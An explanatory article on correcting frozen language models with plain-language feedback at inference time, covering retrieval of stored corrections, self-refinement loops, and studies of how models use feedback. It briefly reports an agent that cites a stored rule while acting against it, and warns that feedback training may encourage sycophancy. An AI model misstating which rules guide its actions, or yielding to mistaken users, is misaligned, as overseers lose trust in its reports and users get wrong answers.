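# Correcting language models in plain language at inference time, without changing their weights

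## How a frozen model can be corrected with text

People can correct a language model at inference time, when the trained model is in use, by telling it in ordinary language what it did wrong or should do differently. The model receives the correction as text in its input. Replying "no, I meant the other file" to a chatbot is one example. Developers do this more systematically by storing past corrections, searching them for each new request, and adding what they find to the model's input. The method is cheap and quick because it requires no retraining, but it leaves open whether a correction will outlast the conversation, how widely it will apply, and whether someone can later find and remove it.

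### Weights, context and retrieval

A language model takes text and computes a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. A program picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process. The model's weights are the numbers that determine how it computes these probabilities, and a large model has billions of them. Developers set the weights during training by repeatedly adjusting them so that the model predicts its training text better. A frozen model's weights stay fixed while people use it.

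When the weights are fixed, a user can still change the context, which is all the text the model receives when it produces an answer. The context includes the latest request, the earlier turns of the conversation, any documents or tool results, and usually a standing prompt, the instructions that the deployer attaches to every request. The maximum length of the context is called the context window. Agents, which are models running in a loop with tools such as a file editor or a command line, reach this limit soonest because each action adds more text.

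A long list of corrections would crowd the window, and most entries would have no bearing on the request at hand. Systems therefore use retrieval, which selects the stored entries that seem relevant. The usual method relies on embeddings. A separate model converts each text into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, such that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. For a new input x and a stored entry m, with vectors e(x) and e(m), the system computes the cosine of the angle between them,

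sim(x, m) = e(x) · e(m) / (‖e(x)‖ ‖e(m)‖),

and copies the highest-scoring entries into the context. Similar meaning is only a stand-in for relevance, though. A rule about deleting temporary files applies to nearly every programming task and resembles the wording of almost none. One remedy appears in the memory system that Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, tested: each entry carries a search key phrased as the question a future agent would ask in the middle of a task, and the agent decides for itself when to search.

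### Why deployed models usually stay frozen

The alternative is fine-tuning, further training that changes the weights. Full fine-tuning adjusts all of them. A cheaper variant, *LoRA* (2021), short for low-rank adaptation, leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of added ones, called an adapter. Suppose one layer of the model multiplies its input v by a weight matrix W with k rows and d columns. The adapter adds a second path through two thin matrices, A with r rows and d columns and B with k rows and r columns, so that the layer now computes

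Wv + BAv.

Training adjusts only A and B, which together hold r(k + d) numbers instead of kd. For a square matrix of side 4,096 and r = 8, that is 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, *LoRA* reports up to 10,000 times fewer trainable weights. B usually starts at zero, so an untrained adapter has no effect, and after training the developer can add BA into W and run the model with no extra computation, as *BaLoRA* (2026) explains. Although W stays fixed during training, the model still counts as changed because the adapter acts on every input from then on.

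Even with adapters, most organizations leave their deployed models alone, and money is only part of the reason. Tablan and colleagues, who work for a company that builds memory for agents, list the training infrastructure, the risk of forgetting, and a new round of evaluation and safety testing for every update. Speed matters too: learning from each interaction as it happens would take weight updates so frequent that *Revolutionizing Long-Term Memory in AI* (2026) judges them impractical. Forgetting here means catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material damages abilities the model already had. *Dynamic Mixture of Latent Memories for Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) finds that methods which absorb experience through weight updates remain exposed to it. The re-testing follows from the same fact about weights. One set of them serves every input, so a change made for one fault can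 alter answers anywhere, and yesterday's test results no longer vouch for today's model. (A change to a prompt that all users share can do some of this as well, and a careful deployer re-tests after that too.)

Many users cannot change a model's weights. Companies that sell access to a model over the internet generally keep the weights private, so customers can fine-tune it only if the company offers that as a service. OpenAI is withdrawing its self-serve fine-tuning service, according to its *Deprecations* page. On May 7, 2026, it closed the service to organizations that had never used it, and on January 6, 2027, the remaining active customers will lose the ability to start new training jobs. Existing fine-tuned models will run only until OpenAI retires their base models.

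Keeping a model's weights frozen is a convention, and researchers have begun to depart from it. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), a model with 27 billion weights diagnosed its own failures and edited its own weights within a single conversation, without conventional training, and did significantly better on 490 problems it had not seen. Unlike the methods that follow, this improvement needs no added text.

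### The common form

The methods for correcting a frozen model look very different in practice, but one equation covers them:

y = f(x, M(x)).

Here x is the input, f is the frozen model, y is its output, and M(x) is the correction text that the system supplies with x. *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same formula for agents that accumulate experience. The lookup M(x) already appears in *MemPrompt* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2022), an early system that stored users' corrections for GPT-3. A correction replaces M with M′, whereas fine-tuning would replace f with f′.

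When M(x) is empty, the model behaves exactly as it did before anyone corrected it. In *Voice Memory for Agentic Speech Recognition* (2026), for example, a frozen model repairs speech transcripts using a short document of rules, and with a blank document the system is the standard one. M can also be transferred between models. Tablan and colleagues had two different models use each other's memory stores, and each did better than it had with no memory, though they also cite earlier work in which a borrowed memory made a model worse. However, f limits what a correction can achieve. Text in the context can direct the model's existing abilities, but, as *Dynamic Mixture of Latent Memories for Self-Evolving Agents* objects, it does not improve the model itself. Because f outputs probabilities, a correction makes the wanted behavior more likely but does not guarantee it.

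The idea is older than language models. Schank (1980), in *Language and Memory*, proposed that when an experience breaks a routine, people store it at the step where the routine broke. Someone who once had to pay before eating at a particular Boston restaurant will recall that visit the next time a cashier asks for money early. Riesbeck (1981), in *Failure-Driven Reminding for Incremental Learning*, turned this into a program. When a rule failed, the program attached the failure and its correction to the rule, left the rule otherwise unchanged, and retrieved the episode when the rule failed again. It modified the rule only when the exceptions fell into classes. This work is a precursor of case-based reasoning, the practice of solving new problems from the solutions to similar old ones, and Madaan and colleagues credit both men.

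### One correction in five places

Suppose a programmer finds a coding agent's scratch scripts scattered through a project and writes, "Clean up temporary files before finishing." *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example of a correction that should outlast the task. The correction's later effect depends almost entirely on where it is stored.

If nobody does anything further, the correction stays in the current conversation. M(x) is then just the earlier turns, and the agent will probably delete the scripts. A new conversation starts without the correction, and a long one can lose it when the system replaces old turns with a summary (compaction).

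The system can also save the correction to a correction memory. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, the documentation for memory in the coding agent Claude Code, describes a version in which the model takes notes from the user's corrections and saves them as text files. At the start of every later session, the agent loads up to the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of an index file, and it opens the more detailed files when it needs them. M(x) then depends on what the model chose to write down and on which notes it, or a retrieval step, later selects.

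The programmer can instead put the sentence in the standing prompt, which for Claude Code is a file named CLAUDE.md. M(x) then contains the sentence for every x, so no retrieval step can miss it. But the sentence takes up room in every session, including those that create no files, and competes with every other instruction in the prompt. Anthropic advises keeping the file under 200 lines because longer files reduce adherence. The model may still ignore the instructions, which Anthropic describes as "context, not enforced configuration".

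An automatic check does not depend on the model's attention in the same way. Claude Code lets users attach commands, called hooks, to fixed points in the agent's work, including the moment when it stops. A hook could list the files left behind and, if it finds scratch scripts, block the stop and return the reason to the model, which then continues. That reason becomes part of M(x). The hook also places a program between the model's output and the outside world, which the equation leaves out, but f does not change. Anthropic warns that a stop hook runs whenever the model finishes responding, not only when the task is complete, so a naive version would tell the agent to delete files it still needs for its next step. A script also has to identify temporary files by their name or location. Where that takes judgment, the hook can ask a second model, though the answer is less predictable.

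The remaining option is to put the correction in the weights. A developer would collect examples of agents cleaning up after themselves, fine-tune the model on them, then test and deploy it. The model might then clean up for every user without any instruction in its context. But the programmer would have no line of text to open and delete. The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) describes memory held in weights as hard to audit, hard to delete from and expensive to update. It gives these problems as the reason most deployed agents use stores that people can inspect.

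### Kinds of correction and of feedback

The instruction "Clean up temporary files" corrects a model's working method. Other corrections concern facts ("the API tests need a local Redis database"), misunderstood intent, or taste ("use two-space indentation"). These categories overlap, because one programmer's taste becomes a team's required method once the team writes it down. The type of correction determines who can tell whether it is right and whether the model has followed it. A factual correction can be checked outside the conversation, and it can go out of date. The record of what the agent did shows whether it followed a method. A correction of taste can be judged only by the person whose taste it is. Users can correct a misunderstanding of their intent without knowing the answer to their question. For example, someone who asks GPT-3 for a word similar to "good" and gets "wood" can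 see that the model took the question to be about sound.

Feedback can also come from software, such as a test suite reporting that a program fails or a second model criticizing a draft. *LLM-as-RNN* (2026) distinguishes two cases. If the system has the right answer, it can write an error message stating what it expected and what it got. If it has only general standards, such as relevance and coherence, a model acting as judge writes a critique. That critique can be wrong, and a system that stores it keeps the mistake.

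The amount of information in the feedback makes a large difference. Tablan and colleagues ran agents four times through 97 simulated customer-service tasks at a bank, with a memory that carried over between trials. One version learned after each attempt only whether it had succeeded. Another also received, after a failure, the sequence of actions that would have worked. The open-weights model Mistral Large succeeded 1.6 times as often as the same agent without memory when it learned only whether it had succeeded, and 2.6 times as often when it also received corrections. With corrections, it solved 22 of the 84 tasks that the memoryless agent never solved. Without them, the agent could record what to avoid after a failure but could not confirm what to do instead. The corrections came from the benchmark's answer key, so they were always right, whereas corrections from a manager or customer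 can be wrong.

### Three questions made measurable

Persistence is two quantities that often go under one name. Retention asks whether the correction is still present in the text the model receives. Compliance asks whether the model's behavior follows it on the occasions where it applies. If R is the share of those occasions on which the text is present, c₁ the rate of compliance when it is present and c₀ the rate when it is absent, then

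overall compliance = R c₁ + (1 − R) c₀.

Neither c₀ nor 1 − c₁ is small. Zhou and colleagues tested six models on 29 preferences drawn from real corrections of coding agents. The models satisfied 31.6 percent of the preferences with no rules in the context and 55.0 percent with the full list. They would therefore have violated nearly half of the preferences even with a perfect store, and still satisfied about a third with a store that had lost everything. Tablan and colleagues instead measure the hold rate, which is the probability that an agent that passes a task on one trial passes it on the next. It was 0.88 for the agent that learned from verdicts alone. Because the hold rate is based only on outcomes, it mixes R and c₁, although Tablan and colleagues treat it as a measure of retained knowledge.

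Testing whether a correction generalizes requires new cases both inside and outside its scope, which is the set of future situations to which the person meant it to apply. A tester would give the agent a different project in which it has to write a scratch script, and see whether it cleans up afterward. The tester would also give it a task whose user wants the intermediate files kept, and see whether it leaves them there. The second test is needed because an agent that deletes everything would get a perfect score on the first. The bank experiment provides little evidence about generalization because the agent met the same 97 tasks each time. Its gains show that it could reuse a correction when the same problem came back.

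A correction is auditable to the extent that a person can read it, trace it, test it and revoke it. Reading is easy when corrections are stored as plain text. Tracing a correction means finding both its origin and the actions it influenced. *Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules* (2026) gives an example of a rule whose origin can be traced because it is stored with its scope, its rationale, the date and the reviewer's comment that prompted it. Evidence of a rule's influence can be misleading, because an agent may cite a rule it isn't following. In a worked example from *MemoSync* (2026), a system in which a coding agent cites its stored rules as it works, the agent cites a rule that order totals must come from stored prices while announcing that it will take the total from the customer's request.

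So a citation does not show that the rule had any effect, and its effect has to be tested. Faithfulness means that the content of a stored lesson causes the behavior credited to it. Zhao and colleagues test for this by blanking out a lesson, scrambling it, or swapping in an irrelevant one, then checking whether the agent's behavior changes. Altering condensed lessons often barely changed the behavior, whereas altering full records of past attempts usually hurt performance. Revocation needs a similar test. After an entry is deleted from M, copies may survive in the conversation, in a summary of it, or in another note the model wrote, so the agent has to be run again to see whether it still deletes the files.

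## Revising an answer within one conversation

The simplest place to correct a model is in the conversation where it made the mistake. The user objects to an answer, and the model writes a new one with both the original answer and the objection in its context. A program can automate this exchange by having a model write the criticism. Most of the research is on this automated version, and the results depend heavily on the source of the criticism.

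### Draft, critique, revise

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, gave the loop its standard form a year after several of them had built MemPrompt. A single frozen model does all the writing, under three different prompts:

1. The model receives a generation prompt and the task x, and writes a first draft y₀.
2. It receives a feedback prompt, the task and the current draft yₜ, and writes a critique.
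3. A program ends the loop if the critique contains a signal to stop or if the loop has reached its limit, which was four rounds in the experiments.
4. Otherwise the model receives a refinement prompt, the task and every draft and critique so far, and writes yₜ₊₁. The loop returns to step 2.

The feedback prompt includes sample critiques that each propose a change to a particular phrase or line. In one example, the draft is a function that adds the numbers from 1 to N one at a time. The critique calls this slow and proposes the formula N(N + 1)/2, which the next draft uses.

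Self-refinement worked well on loosely defined writing tasks. When GPT-4 had to write a sentence containing up to 30 given concepts, its coverage score rose from 15.0 to 45.0 percent. Its preference score for dialogue replies rose from 25.4 to 74.6 percent, though GPT-4 was one of the judges, alongside human raters. Specific critiques mattered most when the task was to reverse a text's sentiment. ChatGPT scored 43.2 with specific critiques, 31.2 with generic ones and zero when it revised without any.

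Mathematics was the exception, as GPT-4's score rose only from 92.9 to 93.1 percent and GPT-3.5's did not change. The problem was in step 2, where 94 percent of the time ChatGPT's critique was that everything looked good. When an outside source flagged the wrong answers, the gain grew to more than 5 points.

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to agents, which restart the whole task instead of editing a draft. After an evaluator scores an attempt, the model uses the score and the record of the attempt to write a short reflection on what went wrong. This reflection goes into the context of the next attempt. The agent keeps only the last one to three reflections and uses them to retry the same task. Carrying them over to other tasks requires a correction memory.

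In AlfWorld, a set of text-based household tasks such as finding a spatula, the agent completed 130 of 134 tasks over 12 trials. Its evaluator was a crude rule that triggered a reflection when the agent kept repeating an action to no effect or had taken more than 30 actions. On HumanEval, a test of short Python programs, *Reflexion* scored 91 percent using unit tests that the model wrote and ran, compared with 80 percent for GPT-4 alone. On one set of questions, the written reflection added 8 points beyond what the agent gained from seeing its previous attempt.

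### Self-correction without outside information

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, raised the main early objection by asking why a model that can recognize that its answer is wrong did not give the right one in the first place. They tested intrinsic self-correction, in which the model reviews its answer with no outside information. On the grade-school word problems in GSM8K, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5 percent to 91.5 after one round of review and 89.0 after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about common sense fell from 75.8 percent to 38.1. The wrong options in that test look somewhat relevant, so asking the model to reconsider easily leads it to switch to one of them.

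Earlier studies had reported gains on the same tests, which Huang and colleagues attributed to three features of the experiments. One was that some methods, including *Reflexion* on question answering, used the answer key to decide when to stop revising. GPT-4's score on the word problems rose to 97.5 percent with the key, but revision is unnecessary when the correct answers are already known.

Other experiments started with a weak first prompt and put clearer instructions in the feedback prompt. For the concept-coverage task from *Self-Refine*, Huang and colleagues moved those instructions into the first prompt. The model then scored 81.8 percent without self-correction, and adding self-correction lowered the score to 75.1 percent.

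The third problem was inefficient use of compute. A debate among copies of a model used nine responses per question and scored 83.0 percent on the word problems, while a majority vote over nine independent answers scored 88.2 percent.

The objection applies to reasoning tasks in which the model has only its own draft to go on, not to cases in which a user or a test suite reports a fault. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (Petrova and Vejsiu, 2026) later sharpened this distinction by describing a "self-correction blind spot", in which models reliably fix an error that the context attributes to someone else but fail to fix the same error in their own output. On that account, models often have the ability to correct their own errors, but nothing triggers it.

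### Repairs and breakages

A round of revision does two things at once. It repairs some wrong answers and breaks some right ones. Let a be the starting accuracy, b the share of right answers that the round breaks, and r the share of wrong answers that it repairs. Then

new accuracy = a(1 − b) + (1 − a)r.

Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and a review breaks 10 percent of its right answers and repairs 20 percent of its wrong ones. It loses 8 answers and gains 4, so accuracy falls from 0.80 to

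0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.76.

The loop corrects wrong answers at twice the rate that it makes right answers wrong, but it still lowers accuracy because there were four times as many right answers as wrong ones to begin with.

Subtracting a from the new accuracy leaves (1 − a)r − ab, so revision helps only when

r > b × a/(1 − a).

In the example, r would have to exceed 0.40. *Confidence v.s. Critique* separated the two rates in 2024, and *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) shows how steeply the required r rises with initial accuracy. The multiplier a/(1 − a) is 3 at 75 percent accuracy and 19 at 95 percent. A model that starts at 95 percent will lose accuracy if it changes more than one in 19 of its right answers to wrong ones, even if it corrects every answer that was wrong.

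Repeating the loop does not escape this. If b and r stay the same from round to round, accuracy moves toward r/(r + b) wherever it started. With the rates above that value is two thirds, and the model goes from 0.80 to 0.76, then 0.732, then 0.712. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) gives the general form,

accuracy after t rounds = U − αᵗ(U − a),

where, in the notation used here, U = r/(r + b) and α = 1 − b − r. It treats U as an upper bound on what repeated self-correction can reach. For a model that begins above U, the same number is the level to which it sinks.

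Published results usually give only the accuracy before and after revision, which hides how often the model broke right answers and how often it repaired wrong ones. Reitich worked backward from GPT-4's first round of review on 200 word problems, in which the number of right answers fell from 191 to 183. GPT-4 must have broken between 8 and 17 right answers and repaired between 0 and 9 wrong ones. In the run that used the answer key, the loop never changed a right answer, so it must have made exactly four repairs.

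The two rates also depend on what the model reads during the revision. Reitich had one small model solve 500 arithmetic problems again after reading another model's worked solutions. With solutions from Mistral, Llama 3.2 repaired 32 of its 81 wrong answers and broke 114 of its 419 right ones, so its accuracy fell from 83.8 to 67.4 percent. With the roles reversed, Mistral repaired 263 of its 327 wrong answers and broke 10 of its 173 right ones, so its accuracy rose from 34.6 to 85.2 percent. Outside information can therefore do a lot of damage when its source, such as a mistaken user, is less reliable than the model that receives it.

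The multiplier is higher for more accurate models, and their remaining errors may also be harder to correct. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) found that 62 percent of GPT-3.5's errors on its test were calculation errors, compared with 22 percent for a stronger DeepSeek model, whose errors more often came from setting up the problem incorrectly. GPT-3.5's correction rate reached 68 percent by the third round, while DeepSeek's levelled off at 20 percent after the first. The idea that DeepSeek corrected fewer errors because its errors were "deeper" is still a hypothesis, and the comparison covers only a few models.

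The other way to improve the balance is to make fewer answers worse. In *CyberCorrect* (2026), 22.7 percent of naive retries made the output worse. The rate fell to 8.2 percent when the program ended a loop that had stopped improving the output, detected answers that flipped back and forth, and kept earlier versions so it could restore one. All of these safeguards need a way to tell a better draft from a worse one.

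### Reviews by 2026 models

The 2023 results come from models that are now several generations old. *SIRIS* (Hwang, Cho and colleagues, November 2026) tests how thirteen recent models review their answers. In each problem, the model chooses the best of four designs for a system that serves language models. It can read a simulator's recommendation and the simulator's code, in which the researchers have planted a flaw. The flaw makes the recommendation wrong on half of the problems and leaves it correct on the other half. After the model chooses, the researchers ask it in a second message to review its choice and name any limitation of the simulator that matters, without telling it whether the choice was right.

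There were 58 problems, and each model attempted every problem three times, for 174 attempts. The published counts give both rates directly:

| Model | Right before review | Right answers broken | Wrong answers repaired | Right after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 87.9% | 1 of 153 | 14 of 21 | 95.4% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 78.7% | 1 of 137 | 14 of 37 | 86.2% |
| Grok 4.7 | 58.6% | 9 of 102 | 23 of 72 | 66.7% |
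| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51.1% | 10 of 89 | 31 of 85 | 63.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 51.1% | 15 of 89 | 17 of 85 | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 50.0% | 1 of 87 | 0 of 87 | 49.4% |

Twelve of the thirteen models gained from the review, and the other, Gemini 3.5 Flash, lost a single answer. GPT-6 Astra gained even though it started at a level where the multiplier is above 7. Most 2023 models would have lost accuracy at that level, but Astra changed almost no correct answers to wrong ones. GPT-5.6 Terra followed the older pattern, correcting only slightly more answers than it spoiled.

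However, this test gives the model more help than the one Huang and colleagues used. The review message includes a hint that the simulator may have a relevant limitation, and the model gets a chance to open files it skipped the first time. GPT-5.6 Sol had read the flawed code in 4 percent of its first turns and in 80 percent of conversations by the end, which may explain many of its repairs. That cannot explain the gains of GPT-6 Astra, which always read the flawed code before its first answer. Extra computation might explain them, but Hwang and colleagues did not test this by giving the models the same computation without the review.

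The wording of the request also affected the outcome. In a smaller side experiment, the researchers told the models to compare how a flaw affects each candidate and not to switch just because a flaw exists. The models solved both problems of a matched pair in 37 of 60 attempts, compared with 31 with the ordinary review. In a second batch, the counts were 37 and 30.

### When the criticism is right

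A model may fail to use even reliable outside criticism. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models do under nearly ideal conditions. When a solver model answers a question incorrectly, a feedback model comments on the attempt. The feedback model has the correct answer, and a full worked solution where the dataset includes one. A filter masks the final answer wherever it appears in the comments. The solver then tries again with the whole history in its context, for up to ten rounds. Questions answered correctly are not retried, so b is zero and accuracy cannot fall.

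The researchers compared three grades of feedback. The lowest only told the solver that its answer was wrong. For the middle grade, the solver was given the correct answer and wrote an explanation of its mistake, which it then had to use. For the highest, a stronger model, GPT-4.1 mini, wrote the explanation. Better feedback raised accuracy. With the highest grade, Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3 percent on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with only 30 questions. That was 26.7 points, or eight questions, more than with the lowest grade. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it reached 96.5 percent, 10.6 points more than with the lowest grade.

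Every solver still leveled off below its target accuracy, the score it would have reached by using all the feedback it received. Most of the improvement came in the first two to four rounds. After ten rounds, even the best models were 15 to 25 percent short of the target on AIME and 3 to 8 percent short on GPQA. The worst results came on an artificial task, multiplying five-digit numbers by the rules of base 16, where no model scored above 20 percent.

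Jiang and colleagues then used a model to sort, by cause, the questions that Claude 3.7 still got wrong at the end, with and without its extended reasoning mode. Human annotators agreed with the model's sorting in 96 percent of the cases they checked. In 62.8 to 100 percent of the remaining errors, depending on the test, Claude had received sound feedback but failed to act on it. Bad feedback explained most of the rest.

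In one published example, Llama 4 Scout answers "wheat" to a multiple-choice question about which crop began the Third Agricultural Revolution. The feedback model replies that the mistake was tying the revolution to that one widely known crop, and suggests considering which crop came first. Llama 4 Scout answers "wheat" again and repeats its original argument. Models often stuck to wrong answers like this on multiple-choice tests, where they could in principle have worked through the options by elimination.

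The cause is unknown, but the study rules out several candidates:

- Confidence does not explain it. The probability that a model gave to the words of its first answer did not predict whether it would end up correct.
- Familiarity does not either. Answers about much-viewed Wikipedia subjects were no more resistant than answers about obscure ones.
- The number of reasoning steps in a problem had little relation to resistance.
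- The questions themselves are not to blame, since different models got stuck on different ones.

Making the solver's output more random with each round helped very little. It helped more to draw 25 answers, discard those the solver had already tried and pick from the rest, but the scores still fell short of the target.

In *Feedback Friction*, the feedback model could not reveal the answer, whereas a user who knows the answer can state it in an ordinary correction. *Feedback Friction* therefore measures how well a model works from a hint, which is harder than working from a stated answer.

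### Feedback from users

In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (September 2026), Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend studied the kind of comments users actually type, in response to earlier work that had concluded such feedback was too noisy to be of much use. A model revised each faulty response twice, once with the user's comment and once with only an instruction to improve the response. The researchers then checked whether each revision had resolved the issue.

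Half of the study used artificial errors, so that the right answer was known. A model took good responses to 500 difficult prompts and planted a small error in each, in four different ways. One was to drop a crucial detail, such as the condition in a database command that limits a deletion to inactive users. The same model wrote short, casual feedback, as a hurried user might. The other half of the study used 1,000 comments from real conversations.

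| Data and revising model | Resolved without feedback | Resolved with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors, Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Planted errors, Qwen3-8B | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Real conversations, Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% |
| Real conversations, Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% |

For the small model on planted errors, the paper's detailed results give 49.2 and 80.8 percent instead, but the gain is a little over 30 points either way. The large model found most planted errors without feedback, so feedback could add less. As in *Feedback Friction*, the gain depended on the comment's content. For the small model, a comment that explained the fix added 31.6 points, one that only named the problem added 16.7, and one that amounted to "wrong" added 10.3.

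The figures for real conversations are less reliable. A judge model decided whether a revision had addressed the comment. Its agreement with human annotators, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance), was 0.81 for the planted errors and only 0.24 for the real conversations. In many real comments, the user says that something is wrong but not what would be right, so even a person often cannot tell whether the revision solved the problem.

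The researchers also kept only the real comments that would improve the answer for anyone who asked the same question. A model judged that 47.9 percent qualified, and a human reviewer agreed with 86.1 percent of a sample of these verdicts. The filter removed comments such as a user asking for a pasta recipe and then adding that it should be vegan. That is a valid correction within the conversation, and a model has no way to guess it, so feedback probably helps even more with the comments that the study left out. Whether a comment would help other people starts to matter when a system saves it and applies it to them.

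Don-Yehiya and colleagues also found a reason why earlier studies saw so little benefit from feedback. Those studies asked a model which of the two revisions was better. When Gemini 3.1 Pro made this comparison without seeing the user's comment, it tended to pick the revisions that the large model had written without feedback. In cases where only the revision with feedback had fixed the issue, Gemini picked the large model's fixed version 54.6 percent of the time for planted errors and 34 percent of the time for real conversations. For the small model's revisions, the shares were 80.9 and 54 percent.

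Some of the apparent mistakes on real conversations may be labeling errors, given the low kappa. The result for planted errors is firmer, and a further test suggests that it arises because a model is worse at recognizing a fix for an error it cannot find itself. When judging the small model's revisions, Gemini 3 Flash chose correctly 87.7 percent of the time on errors that Gemini could fix unaided and 72.2 percent on errors it needed feedback to fix. The revisions made without feedback contained more changes of tone and layout, which the judge seems to have favored.

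In any loop where a model judges whether a draft has improved, keeping the version the model prefers could discard the one draft that contains the user's correction. Once a user has reported a specific fault, asking the model whether that fault is gone is safer than asking which draft is better.

### Training a model to take feedback

Models also differ in how they interpret a brief correction. *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (Klissarov, Cook and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two leading models each write a long explanation and then receive the message "be concise". One rewrites the explanation in a few lines, while the other promises to be concise from then on but leaves the explanation unchanged. The Google DeepMind researchers treat the use of feedback as a skill that a developer can train before deployment. This training changes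 the weights once, after which they stay fixed and the model receives corrections as ordinary text.

The training turns ordinary problems with checkable answers into conversations. A student model attempts a problem and a program checks the answer. If it is wrong, a teacher model comments and the student tries again. The teacher can be a copy of the same model because it also has the reference solution or the test results, though its instructions forbid it to reveal the answer. A correct answer at any turn earns a reward of 1, and running out of turns earns 0. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the student's weights to make rewarded behavior more likely. If the training works, the student learns to use the comments.

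Before any training, the team tested GPT-5 and three Gemini 2.5 models on hard problems in mathematics, abstract puzzles, programming and general reasoning. All four left many problems unsolved after several turns of feedback, as *Feedback Friction* had found with older models. GPT-5 generally gained more from the feedback than Gemini 2.5 Pro did. A check for leaked answers flagged only 0.3 percent of cases, so leaks cannot explain the gains.

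The trained version of Gemini 2.5 Flash nearly matched the much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro on HardMath2, a set of graduate-level problems in applied mathematics, when both received a teacher's comments. Although it was trained only on mathematics, it also made better use of feedback on other tasks. Its score went from 20.5 to 23.6 on abstract puzzles, from 33.3 to 37.0 on competitive programming and from 42 to 56 on linguistic puzzles. The average gain was about 7 points, two thirds of which came from the linguistic puzzles. Ordinary reinforcement learning on single answers did not change the average.

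In transcripts of one hard problem, the untrained model repeats the same wrong formula after each detailed correction, and gives no reasoning on the last turn. The trained model changes its approach twice and reaches the answer.

The method also helped on tasks with several turns but no teacher, though less evenly. The average score across ten such tasks rose by nearly 5 points, and the score on maze navigation rose from 75.0 to 87.5. However, the score on a code-editing test fell from 21.3 to 18.7, which is a poor sign for using the method in coding agents.

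Klissarov and colleagues also trained a student to predict the teacher's comments without seeing the reference solution. When this model later criticized its own drafts with no outside information, it improved over several rounds and did better than a model that had the informed teacher's help. Training on good criticism can therefore teach a model to produce some of its own, so the failure that Huang and colleagues reported in 2023 is not a fixed property of language models.

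Klissarov and colleagues warn that the training could encourage sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is mistaken. The design gives some grounds for this worry, because the teacher criticizes only wrong answers and bases its feedback on the correct solution. The student therefore never receives mistaken criticism of a correct answer. The experiments with a teacher measure how many wrong answers the model corrects, but not how many right ones it would abandon. Measuring that would require a test in which the teacher also criticizes correct answers.

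## Storing corrections and retrieving them for later inputs

To reuse a correction in a later conversation, a system has to save it, recognize when it applies to a new input, and add it to the context. MemPrompt, which Madaan and colleagues built around GPT-3 in 2022, did this with a table of past questions and a similarity score. Later systems changed what goes into the table and who writes the entries, but they still have to match old corrections to new inputs.

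### One correction in MemPrompt

MemPrompt relies on users being able to spot a misunderstanding even when they do not know the answer. For every question x, GPT-3 writes both an answer y and a statement u of what it took the question to mean. The user corrects u. The exchange about a word similar to "good" goes through these steps:

1. The user asks, "What word is similar to good?" The memory is still empty, so GPT-3 receives only the question and a fixed set of examples. It replies that the homophone of good is wood. Here u is "the homophone of good is" and y is "wood".
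2. The user sees from u that GPT-3 took the question to be about sound, and explains that "similar to" means "with similar meaning".
3. The program adds a row to its table, with the question as the key and the user's explanation as the value.
4. Later, someone asks, "What word is similar to surprised?" The program turns this question into a vector and finds the stored question with the highest cosine similarity.
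5. If the similarity reaches 0.9, the program attaches the stored explanation to the new question. Otherwise GPT-3 receives the question alone.
6. With the explanation attached, GPT-3 replies that the synonym of surprised is amazed.

The last step works because some of the fixed examples in the prompt pair a question with a clarification, followed by an answer that starts by restating the clarification. GPT-3 imitates this pattern, so it starts its answer by stating the task as the user explained it.

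MemPrompt depends on the assumption that similar questions cause the same misunderstanding and need the same correction, which does not always hold. It also accepts users' corrections without checking them. If a user is mistaken or malicious, MemPrompt retrieves the bad explanation for every similar question.

### What the tests on GPT-3 measured

In the main experiments, a program simulated users by supplying a prepared clarification when GPT-3 misunderstood a question. In some runs it gave no clarification for a share of the errors, as real users would, and the memory took longer to fill. On the word tasks, the researchers also tried a simpler alternative, a growing prompt that held as many of the latest corrections as fit within GPT-3's 2,048-token limit, whether or not they were relevant.

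| Task | No memory | Growing prompt | MemPrompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word relations | 37% | 80% | 98% |
| Word scrambling | 77% | 91% | 90% |
| Ethical judgments, feedback by category | 48.3% | not tested | 60.0% |
| Ethical judgments, feedback in free text | 34.4% | not tested | 45.2% |

Each word-relation question was a request for a synonym, an antonym, a homophone, a definition or an example sentence, often in unusual phrasing. The scores on both word tasks measure how often GPT-3 interpreted the request correctly. The researchers did not score the answers separately, but they observed that the answers were almost always correct when the interpretation was. To reach 98 percent, the system had to find the right one of only five kinds of clarification. This is useful, but much easier than matching the corrections people give in ordinary work.

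Retrieval was no more accurate than the growing prompt on word scrambling, which involved restoring words whose letters had been reversed, rotated or otherwise altered. GPT-3 already interpreted two of the five operations correctly at least 95 percent of the time. But the growing prompt cost about three times as much as retrieval and lost old corrections once it was full. Context windows are now far larger, so retrieval is useful more for reducing cost and selecting relevant corrections than for making the corrections fit.

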